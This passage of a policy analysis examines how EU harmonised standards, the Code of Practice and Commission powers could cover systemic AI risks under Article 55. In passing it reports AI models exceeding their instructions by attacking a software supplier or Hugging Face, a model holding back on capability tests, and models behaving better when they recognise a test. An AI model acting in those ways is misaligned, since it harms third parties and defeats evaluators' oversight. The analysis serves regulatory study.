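The Commission would first define the scope in its request, which CEN and CENELEC may accept or refuse. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which covers high-risk systems, shows what they would then have to do. It requires them to describe in each standard how far it covers one or several of the Act's requirements, and the Commission uses that description to decide whether to cite the standard in the Official Journal.

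The description takes the form of an annex that maps the standard's clauses to legal duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards. For an imaginary standard on testing for cyber offence and biological weapons, the annex might look like this:

| Duty in Article 55(1) | Clauses | Extent of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Evaluate the model | 5 to 7 | Cyber offence and biological weapons only |
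| (b) Assess and mitigate systemic risks | 8 | Assessment of the same two risks; no safeguards |
| (c) Track and report serious incidents | None | None |
| (d) Protect the model against cyber-attack | None | None |

The last column specifies which part of each duty the standard covers. If the entry in the first row were just "covered", a provider could argue that clauses 5 to 7 satisfied its whole duty to evaluate, even if it had never tested for manipulation. As the second row shows, a standard that prescribes how to test a model, but not what to do about the result, gives no presumption that the provider's safeguards are good enough.

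### How the Commission restricted EN 18031

If the annex overstates what the standard covers, the Commission can cite the standard with restrictions. It did this in January 2025 with EN 18031, a standard on the cybersecurity of radio equipment such as phones, connected toys and smart watches. Its three parts deal with harm to networks, the protection of personal data and fraud.

The Commission accepted most of the standard but refused the presumption on several points:

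- If a device lets its owner use it without setting a password, following the relevant clauses is not enough.
- For some toys and childcare equipment, the manufacturer must ensure that parents or guardians can control access.
- For devices that handle money, the Commission considered none of the listed methods of securing software updates sufficient on its own.
- Passages headed "rationale" or "guidance" give no presumption at all.

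These restrictions are narrower than one that excluded a whole AI risk would be. The password restriction removes the presumption in a particular situation and leaves the rest of the same duty covered. A citation stating that a standard gave no presumption for harmful manipulation or loss of control would therefore not be unusual.

Because guidance passages are excluded, drafters could also split the risks within a single standard, with binding test methods for cyber offence and biology in the body and advice on the other risks in an informative annex. Only the binding part would affect providers' legal position.

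A restriction can remove a clause's legal effect but cannot improve the clause. If a cyber standard set no minimum number of attempts, the Commission could withhold the presumption of conformity but could not add one. Under the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation, the Commission can also restrict or withdraw a reference it has already published if a member state or the European Parliament objects to the standard. A test that no longer worked could therefore lose its legal effect before CEN and CENELEC had finished revising it.

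### Which documents could cover the remaining risks

Other official texts could cover the risks that the standard leaves out. The table ranks the available texts by legal effect. The times are approximate, and those for the standards bodies' less formal documents are typical targets.

| Instrument | Who has to agree | Time | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| European standard, requested and cited by the Commission | National standards bodies, in a weighted vote after a public enquiry, then the Commission | Six years on average | Presumption of conformity for what it covers |
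| Common specifications | The Commission, with a committee of member states | Only after a request for a standard has failed | The same presumption |
| Code of Practice | Independent experts, who drafted it, and the Commission, which assesses it; each provider decides whether to sign | About a year | Helps a provider demonstrate compliance |
| Commission guidelines | The Commission | A few months | Show how the Commission interprets the law, but do not bind the courts |
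| Technical specification | National standards bodies, by vote, without a public enquiry | One to two years | No presumption, but evidence of good practice |
| Technical report | National standards bodies, by simple majority | About a year | None; it only informs |
| Workshop agreement | The participants in the workshop | Under a year | None, though companies can adopt it |

A European standard that the Commission has not requested and cited, such as the draft on AI-enhanced nudging, would rank with the technical specifications.

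Common specifications, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts itself, could also fill gaps. The European Commission's *Article 41* shows that they too can give a partial presumption, but only under certain conditions. The Commission must first have asked for a harmonised standard, and the standards bodies must have refused, missed the deadline, not followed the request or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard in the Official Journal or expected there within a reasonable period.

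These conditions do not appear to be met today, because no standardisation request for general-purpose models is public. A later request limited to cyber offence and biology would probably not meet them for manipulation and loss of control. The Commission would have to request standards on those two as well and wait for the attempt to fail. A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables* describes common specifications as an "exceptional fall back solution". Under the same recital, the Commission should take account of delays caused by technical complexity, which would be the likely cause of delay here. According to MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays*, officials have not been considering common specifications even for high-risk systems, whose standards are late.

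The Commission can no longer give the Code "general validity" throughout the EU. It could do so by formally approving the Code under the earlier text of Article 56, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, but the 2026 amendments removed that power. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its conclusion. Legislators explained in the recitals that formal approval was unnecessary because codes have limited legal effect.

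Commission guidelines would be quicker, but the existing ones for general-purpose models deal with other questions, such as who counts as a provider after several companies have developed or modified a model, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on such models. The Commission would have to write new guidelines on how to test for manipulation or loss of control.

A technical specification may suit those two risks better than its low legal rank suggests. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate models with "standardised protocols", and a technical specification is one, even though it gives no presumption of conformity. A provider that ignored it would probably have to explain why its own method was as good. CEN and CENELEC also review technical specifications after a few years and can turn successful ones into European standards. In its 2025 request for high-risk systems, the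 Commission asked for harmonised standards and, "if necessary", other documents on the same subjects. For general-purpose models, it could likewise request a harmonised standard for some risks and technical specifications for the others.

### Would a standard for two risks end reliance on the Code?

The wording of Article 55(2) could disrupt this arrangement. Providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published" (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu). Legislators did not specify what happens if that standard covers only two of the four risks.

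Read literally, the phrase means that providers can no longer rely on the Code for anything in Article 55 once any harmonised standard is published. A provider that had followed the Code on manipulation would then have to defend its methods as "alternative adequate means of compliance", even if the standard did not cover manipulation.

Lawyers could also apply the phrase duty by duty. A standard on cyber and biology tests would then replace the Code for the whole duty to evaluate models, including evaluation for manipulation and loss of control. The Code would still apply to incident reporting and to protecting the model against attack. This reading fits Article 55(1), which lists duties rather than risks, but a split regime needs the Code to cover evaluation for manipulation and loss of control.

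On a risk-by-risk reading, the Code would remain available for whatever the standard left out. Three passages support this reading. The next sentence of Article 55(2) limits a standard's effect to what it covers, so it would be odd if its effect on the Code were unlimited. Recital 117 refers to a standard that the AI Office has assessed "as suitable to cover the relevant obligations" (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 117 Implementation of harmonised codes of practice by the EU Commission*). Under Article 41, a new standard replaces only the parts of common specifications that cover the same obligations.

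The risk-by-risk reading of Article 55(2) is the most convincing, because under the other readings a partial standard would reduce legal certainty for the risks it did not cover. An opponent could still use the comparison with Article 41 against it, since legislators wrote "or parts thereof" there and may have meant something different by leaving it out of Article 55(2).

The word "published" is also unclear, since it could refer to the standards bodies' release of a text or to the Commission's later citation of it. CEN and CENELEC released EN 18031 in August 2024, about five months before the Commission cited it. If the Code lost its role on release, providers could spend months unable to rely on either the Code or a presumption of conformity. Recital 117 again supports the more sensible reading, that the Code keeps its role until the AI Office has assessed the standard.

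Even the literal reading might do little harm. Providers must show alternative means of compliance if they do not adhere to an approved code "or" do not comply with a harmonised standard. If failing either condition were enough, every signatory would already have to show alternative means, because no standard exists. The duty must therefore apply only to providers that do neither, and it seems not to cover one that still adheres to the Code. At worst, that provider could present its work under the Code as its alternative means.

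The 2026 amendments abolished the procedure for approving codes, but Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code. The recital on this change confirms that providers can rely on codes assessed as adequate. It cites Article 54(2), which concerns authorised representatives, but presumably means Article 55(2).

The Commission has already accepted partial use of the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and the Commission required it to show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. This is an imperfect precedent for a standard that covers only some risks, because the Code's chapters correspond to different duties, while the four risks share one chapter and the same duties. The Commission could state its interpretation in the request or in guidelines, but only the Court of Justice can give a binding answer. Legislators could avoid a dispute by adding "to the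 extent covered" to the sentence.

### One provider under a split regime

Suppose a company called Halden wants to release a model after the Commission has cited the imaginary standard above. Halden has signed the Code, and the risk-by-risk reading applies.

| Risk | What Halden follows | What it must show about its tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | The standard | That it followed the prescribed method |
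| Biological weapons | The standard | That it followed the prescribed method |
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | The Code | That its own assessment is sound |
| Harmful manipulation | The Code | That its own tests and tiers are sound |
| Loss of control | The Code | That its own tests and tiers are sound |

In the cyber tests, Halden gives the model the number of attempts, the tools and the budget that the standard requires. The model breaks into a simulated company network in nine attempts out of ten. If the Commission doubts that the test was demanding enough, it has to prove that following the standard did not satisfy the duty to evaluate. Because the standard does not specify any safeguards, Halden must still show that its restrictions on hacking requests reduce the risk to an acceptable level before it can release the model.

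For manipulation, Halden runs an experiment with 800 people in two EU countries and finds that one conversation moves opinion by 12 points. No official text sets out whether that is too much, so Halden must define a measurable tier, place the result in it and defend the choice. The Commission can ask why Halden tested in only two countries, or why it did not count false claims, without rebutting any presumption.

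The loss-of-control tests produce 300 runs without serious misbehaviour. Under the Code, Halden has to explain why this is enough, for example because it monitors the model and limits what the model can do without permission. A competitor with the same result might give a different explanation, and the Commission would have to judge each explanation on its merits.

Some behaviour is evidence about both a risk the standard covers and one it leaves out. During a cyber test, Halden's model attacks a software supplier outside its assignment, as GPT-6 Astra did in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations. The attack's success is evidence of cyber capability, which the standard covers, but because the model exceeded its instructions, the attack is also evidence about loss of control, which the standard excludes. Unless the drafters require providers to pass such findings on to the loss-of-control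 assessment, Halden could record the test as properly completed and overlook its most important result, that the model exceeded its instructions.

Halden may also have to do some work twice, because the Code's procedure applies to cyber offence too. Unless the Code is updated to recognise the standard's methods, Halden would have to check that its cyber tests satisfied both texts. A company that followed the standard but had not signed the Code would avoid this duplication, but it would have to show alternative means of compliance for the risks the standard doesn't cover. The Commission has also indicated that non-signatories can expect more requests for information.

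### How the Commission can check risks that no standard covers

Whether or not a standard exists, the Commission can demand documents and other information from providers and evaluate their models itself. These powers come from Articles 91 and 92 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the original AI Act. The 2026 amendments left both articles unchanged.

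The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions on Article 55. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, which could reveal problems that a provider's own report omits.

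After the summer's incidents, the Commission put more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The answers bear directly on loss of control, but no pre-release test in a standard would have produced them.

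One weakness of information requests is that the provider supplies the answers. Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders in which The Future Society and other organisations argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU needs to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results.

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model when the information it has received is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means.

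To gain the technical capacity, the Commission put out a tender worth €9.08 million, with separate lots for all four risks. In February 2026, FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* that it had won the CBRN lot. The research non-profit leads a consortium with SecureBio, which co-developed the Virology Capabilities Test, and SaferAI, which specialises in risk modelling. GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp are subcontractors. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, where it will try to provoke harmful behaviour in models. FAR.AI does not name that lot's main contractor or the winners of the cyber offence and loss of control lots.

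The CBRN contract runs for three years. The consortium will hold workshops with the AI Office to develop scenarios and thresholds, build tests that match them, and assess leading models. It will also help design a standard format for reporting CBRN risks. This work covers several things a harmonised standard on biology would need, above all a threat model and an argument for a threshold.

The Commission will keep its tests private. A standard could not easily do the same, because in 2024 the Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, as the Commission noted in its request. The Commission could use its private tests to check a provider's claims about manipulation or loss of control. It could also use them to rebut a presumption of conformity if a model passed the standard's cyber test but did much worse on a private one.

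A provider cannot check a secret test for faults, so the Commission would probably have to disclose at least the method, some examples and the records of the model's answers before it could restrict a product based on the test's results. With less disclosure, a court might not uphold the restriction.

The Commission is limited more by its budget than by its legal powers. The tender has to cover all four risks, but it would pay for only about five laboratory trials like Active Site's. The amended Act requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but doesn't guarantee a specific sum. The Commission can therefore test some models for some risks, but will have to rely on providers' evidence for the rest. If a standard settled how to test for cyber offence, the Commission's evaluators could spend more of their time on manipulation and loss of control.

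## Whether to split, and where to draw the line

The Commission could request a standard on all four risks, on some of them, or on none for now. It could also divide the work by kind of test instead of by risk. The table sets out four designs.

| Design | What the standard would contain | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Split by risk | Test methods for biological weapons and cyber offence | Manipulation and loss of control |
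| Common process | One risk management procedure for all four risks, with test methods in annexes as they mature | Methods that are not ready |
| Split by measurement | Capability tests for all four risks | Propensities, which experts would judge |
| Waiting | Nothing yet | All four risks, which would stay under the Code of Practice |

None of these would produce a standard soon. Standards take six years on average, so a request in early 2027 would lead to one in 2033, or in 2031 if the Commission meets its four-year target. Drafters therefore have to consider which methods they will still trust in the 2030s.

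### Starting with biology and cyber

A split by risk would give providers legal certainty where testers are closest to agreeing on a method, and let the Commission's evaluators concentrate on the other risks. The EU has regulated other products piece by piece. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes rules that the Commission adopted for medical tests for conditions such as HIV and SARS-CoV-2. These rules leave very little open to interpretation, specifying how many experiments to run, whether laypeople or experts carry out the test, what to record and what results the test must achieve.

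But an HIV test checks for only one infection, so nobody would take its approval as evidence about another. A general-purpose model can pose all four risks at once, and they overlap. Spear phishing, for example, uses persuasion to break into a network, so a cyber standard would test that use of persuasion but not the rest of manipulation. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) raised a related objection to the first draft of US guidance on misuse. It urged the drafters to consider how harms interact instead of concentrating on a short list "to the exclusion of other harms", although it was mainly concerned with problems such as bias.

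Drafters could deal with much of the overlap by requiring providers to pass relevant findings from one assessment to another. The difference in readiness is harder to address. Biology is less ready than cyber, and the other weapons in the CBRN category have few tests of any kind, so a split by risk would in practice standardise cyber and part of CBRN.

The second draft of the same US guidance, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), covers risks selectively. Its seven objectives, from identifying misuse risks to disclosing how the developer manages them, apply to every kind of deliberate misuse. Two appendices give specific advice, one on chemical and biological weapons and one on cyber. The draft quotes an official definition of dangerous models that also mentions evading human control through deception, but no appendix covers this. The draft also excludes accidental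 harm, including much of what the Code means by loss of control.

NIST presented the two fields covered in the appendices as priorities for public safety and national security, not as the ones with the best tests, so its choice does not amount to official support for the usual ranking of the four risks. The draft calls the available approaches "still nascent".

The guidance is also unfinished. Consultation on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, but NIST still listed no final version in early December 2026. European drafters could copy the guidance's layout, but they cannot learn from it how selective coverage works in practice.

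### One process for all four risks

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) argues that standards can proceed before the science is settled. It accepts that the same model can give different outputs on different runs, that evaluation methods are immature, and that models change after release. It therefore proposes defining reproducibility as stable measurements instead of identical outputs. A laboratory would fix the software versions and settings for a first measurement, repeat it under controlled changes, and report how much the results varied.

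The provider would also state which functions it had tested, which interactions it had not tested, and when it planned to test those interactions. If nobody knew a safe threshold, the provider would release the model in stages and monitor it for signs of harm.

The common process design is the closest of the four designs to Bisconti and Galisai's proposal, but it adapts that proposal to the four systemic risks, which they do not discuss. They want general standards for procedures and methods, with separate profiles that set thresholds for sectors such as health care and transport. A profile for medical software can draw on established ways of judging medical products, but an annex on manipulation would have no comparable practice to draw on.

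A common procedure would still improve on what companies do now. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. The standards require a procedure for finding risks, as well as criteria based on the likelihood and severity of harm. The companies mostly start from a fixed list of risks and describe capabilities that would worry them, without linking these to likelihood or severity, so it is unclear whether a company's top tier for cyber represents as much risk as its top tier for biology. A process standard could make providers explain how their tiers compare, even if they could not quantify the comparison.

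The companies' frameworks also use a low-effort early test to trigger a more thorough one, and general standards usually have no such step. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards for frontier AI combine the strengths of both kinds of document.

However, a provider could follow every step of a process standard, choose a poor test of manipulation and still claim the presumption of conformity. There is also disagreement about the procedure itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi et al.) distinguishes three kinds of problem: questions scientists have not resolved, conflicts between AI safety practice and established risk management, and companies' failure to apply what experts agree on. Conflicts with established risk management would be as much of a problem for drafters of a process standard as for drafters of a test method.

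Supporters can answer the paperwork objection by limiting the presumption. The annex on legal coverage could state that the standard covers how a provider organises its assessment of manipulation, but not whether its tests are adequate. Drafters could also publish each set of methods as a separate part, like the three parts of EN 18031. The Commission could then cite the part on cyber, or withdraw it, without affecting the others. Each new part would still need a vote by the national standards bodies, so the process would not be fast.

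Some methods would work for several risks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common basis for trials that compare people with and without a model. It adapts a framework of four kinds of validity from earlier research on experiments and adds a fifth principle, which includes transparency and repeatability. A standard could have a single section on randomised trials that covers biological uplift, persuasion and help for human hackers.

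That part would not be ready to copy from existing texts. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, are still working through the methodological problems of such trials. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a first draft for comment only in late November, with a deadline of 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, a term US agencies now use for advanced AI.)

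### Capability tests for every risk

A split by measurement would put at least part of each of the four risks in the standard. The standard would contain hacking tasks, biology tests, persuasion experiments, and tests of whether a model can work alone for long periods or copy itself. Experts would judge whether the model tends to deceive people or resist control.

NIST has begun to organise its guidance in a similar way, by type of test. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* covers one type, and the draft on uplift covers another. This split makes sense because a fault such as too few attempts can spoil a test of any risk. But NIST writes that consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge", so the split does not avoid the problem of immature methods.

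The boundary between capability and propensity is also less clear than the design requires, because a model that holds back, as GPT-6 Astra did, can get a low capability score. As fewer models fail the capability tests, the assessment of loss of control would depend more on the experts.

The design works better if capability tests are used only to choose which models need a closer look. A model that did well on the tests would not be presumed safe, and its provider would have to submit evidence about its tendencies.

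NIST's draft on misuse includes a method that could help here. Suppose laboratory trials have shown that one model substantially helps people produce a virus. If another model does much worse on written questions about laboratory problems, its developer might reasonably conclude, without running a trial, that the model's risk is manageable.

Medical device makers already borrow evidence in this way. According to Ziosi and colleagues, a manufacturer that relies on the risk analysis of a similar device must systematically assess how the differences between the two could affect the risk. A standard for AI would need the same requirement, because two models with equal scores may differ in how well they help a novice. The method would mainly benefit providers behind the frontier, since there is no stronger model to compare the most capable one with.

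### Waiting for experience with the Code

In Bertuzzi's November 2025 report, the Commission seemed to favour waiting. Its enforcement powers are only a few months old, so it has little experience of how the Code works in practice. Waiting would not suspend any Article 55 duties.

Waiting may not resolve the "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" that Ziosi and colleagues describe in *Open Problems*, because they attribute it to the rapid pace of technological change, which will continue while the Commission waits. They aim to show which problems need work and who should do it, and they do not propose waiting. They also warn against treating an area with few listed problems as mature, because researchers may understand it too poorly to say what the problems are. If the Commission waited for the list of open problems to shrink, it could therefore mistake a short list for a sign of maturity.

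Delay also has drawbacks. If the Commission waited until 2029, a standard developed at the average pace would arrive in about 2035. Bisconti and Galisai point out that without standards every provider has to invent its own proof of compliance and every assessor has to examine evidence that is hard to compare. The Commission can manage this for a handful of companies, but doing so would be much harder if tens of models exceeded the computing threshold.

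The best argument for waiting is that the Commission has a three-year CBRN contract, and it would be sensible to see the results before fixing a method for laboratory trials. That argument is weaker for cyber, where drafters could write rules on testing today.

### Whether effort follows the standard

The choice between the designs depends partly on how providers, researchers and the public would respond to them, and there is little direct evidence on this. A 2026 report for NIST only sketches how to evaluate whether an AI standard achieves goals such as encouraging innovation and reducing harm. Experience in other fields helps with some of the arguments, but the comparisons are loose.

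A split by risk might lead providers to move staff and money to the two risks with a standard. Many American school districts made a similar shift after a 2002 federal law required annual tests in reading and mathematics, giving those subjects more time and others less.

Medical devices offer a weaker hint. According to Pouget and Zuhdi, the regulatory standards encourage manufacturers to include diverse groups of patients in clinical studies but contain few specific requirements, and the studies still lack diversity. Companies may be concentrating on the precise parts of the rules, but the cause could equally be cost or the difficulty of recruiting patients.

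Anthropic relies on biology tests for its chemical and biological thresholds, which suggests that AI companies already tend to test what is easy to test. No standard caused that imbalance, and persuasion researchers ran some of the largest experiments on any of the four risks without a standard to encourage them.

A partial standard would also create an opposite incentive, to put effort into manipulation and loss of control, because a provider would have to defend its own methods there and would face its greatest legal exposure. The strength of that incentive would depend on enforcement. If the Commission rarely questioned providers about those two risks, providers would probably shift effort away from them. A common process standard is less vulnerable to this shift because it would require a documented assessment of each risk.

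### Whether people would read a pass in two risks as safety in all four

Some simple arithmetic shows how misleading such a reading could be. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of posing an unacceptable risk in each of the four areas, and that these chances are independent. Then

chance that all four risks are acceptable = 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

If perfect tests cleared the model for biology and cyber, the chance that its risks were acceptable in all four areas would rise to 0.9², or 81%. Anyone who took the result as proof of general safety would overlook a 19% chance of an unacceptable risk in manipulation, loss of control or both. With imperfect tests, the overall chance of an unacceptable risk would be higher.

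In a small survey by Emmerson and colleagues, only about half of the users said they understood what the risk index did not represent, which suggests that people do make this kind of mistake. But the index is a dashboard, not a legal standard. Ziosi and colleagues' comparisons with aviation and medical devices do not settle the matter either, because they cover how standards set criteria and procedures, not how buyers interpret a partial approval.

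Bisconti and Galisai's statement of scope would be an easy remedy. A standard could require every provider that claims compliance to name the systemic risks for which it has no presumption, in the same place and with the same prominence as the claim. This might not prevent all misunderstanding, but it would stop providers from advertising a pass in cyber as a general certificate of safety. The common process design needs such a statement too, since a provider could claim to have passed four tests when it had only completed a procedure for four risks.

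### Whether early standards preserve weak tests

Official tests can stay in force long after their weaknesses become known, as happened with car emissions. The EU tested cars on a laboratory driving cycle last updated in 1997 and did not begin to replace it until 2017. In the meantime, manufacturers learned to do well in the laboratory. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that some of its diesel cars contained software that recognised the official test and reduced emissions only during the test. An AI model that behaves better when it recognises a test would create the same problem, even if nobody intended that behaviour.

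The usual schedule for revising standards makes this worse. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and the IEC, its electrotechnical counterpart, reviews its own every three to twelve, according to the 2025 comparison by Ziosi and colleagues. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would double almost 13 times in five years. A standard that named today's hacking tasks would be useless for testing leading models well before its first review.

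One solution is to standardise how organisations design tests instead of the tests themselves. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a US draft that takes this approach, with a four-stage method for building evaluations to suit an organisation's objectives. Such a standard would go out of date slowly, but two providers could follow it and produce results that nobody could compare.

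Bisconti and Galisai suggest a middle course, in which the standard requires a library of realistic threats that providers must refresh periodically. For cyber, drafters could add the rules on elicitation, which do not depend on any particular benchmark. A standard can therefore include rules on testing without naming benchmarks, which would risk preserving weak tests. That risk is greater for tests of propensity, because developers can train a model to pass them.

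### What happens to the science of a risk left out

Leaving a risk out of the standard could slow research, because providers would have less reason to pay for better tests, but it could also protect research from a premature legal definition that might lead everyone to measure the wrong thing. There is some support for the concern about slower research in how companies have treated persuasion. Google DeepMind published its large experiments after it had set a threshold for manipulation, while OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its main framework. But two companies are too few to show that the threshold prompted the experiments, and the UK AI Security Institute and academics ran large studies without one.

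The American misuse draft of January 2025 had no appendix on evading human control, but this omission did not prevent later work on the risk. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) reports that in October 2026, three months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and evaluating highly capable agents. The practices do not settle how to measure an agent's tendency to evade human control before an incident occurs.

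A technical specification on manipulation and loss of control could give researchers a common format for their results in the meantime. Pouget and Zuhdi report that ISO and IEC planned a technical specification for AI in functions that keep machinery or vehicles safe, another field with significant uncertainty. The Commission's tender would support research on both risks in any case. The science would suffer most from having no standard, no common format and no funding, and a split does not require that.

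### When the least measurable risk may be the gravest

How well testers can measure a risk doesn't necessarily reflect how much harm it could do. Loss of control might be the gravest of the four risks, but the measurements are too weak to establish whether it is. A rule that covered only measurable risks would therefore leave out a risk for a reason unrelated to its importance.

Companies already differ on whether to require that a risk be measurable. Meta's list of criteria, which Ziosi and colleagues compare with OpenAI's, was similar but left out this condition. In their own recommendations, Ziosi and colleagues include measurability among the criteria a standard could use to decide which risks to cover, alongside plausibility, severity and immediacy. It would be safer to decide whether a standard covers a risk by its severity and plausibility, and to use measurability only to decide how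 the standard covers it.

Aviation shows that a standard can cover a grave risk that nobody can measure directly. The industry accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To demonstrate that by testing alone, using the same rule as for the 300 clean runs in the loss-of-control tests,

required hours without a failure ≈ 3 ÷ (1 ÷ 1,000,000,000) = 3 billion

That is over 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers instead analyse how individual parts can fail and calculate what combinations of failures would do to the aircraft. This works because they can examine the parts separately. Pouget and Zuhdi consider most machine learning systems closer to the human body than to an engine, since nobody designed their internal workings by hand and nobody can check them piece by piece. Drafters have no comparable calculation for loss of control, so they cannot borrow aviation's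 number.

They can follow it in covering such a risk, and other fields offer ways to do so. IEC 61508, the international standard on electronic safety systems, assigns one of four levels according to the danger if a system fails and prescribes stricter measures for the higher levels. Because AI's behaviour is so difficult to verify, the standard's part on software recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems, rather than leaving the subject out.

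A European standard could follow that example by requiring limits on what an agent may do without permission, independent monitoring, and staged release when a provider cannot show that its model's tendencies are safe. These duties would not depend on a reliable cheating rate, but they would concern mitigation more than evaluation, so the standard's annex would have to map them to the part of Article 55 on mitigation. Drafters would also need evidence that the safeguards worked. That is another measurement problem, although testers can attack a monitoring system and count the attacks it misses.

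Dividing requirements by kind is therefore more useful than dividing them by risk. A standard can prescribe a procedure for all four risks, add test methods for each risk when laboratories can reproduce them, and set a pass mark only when someone can connect it to a level of harm. Of the four designs, the common process standard comes closest to this, provided its annex grants no presumption for tests that are not ready. It would also let drafters begin with cyber methods without declaring the other risks less important.

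Someone other than the standards bodies would then have to set the thresholds that involve political choices. Members of CEN and CENELEC said much the same when asked to define acceptable risks to fundamental rights. Pouget and Zuhdi report that the members felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority. Consumer and digital rights groups agreed that such decisions belong in the democratic process. A better persuasion experiment will not determine how much influence over voters is too much, because that is also a political choice.
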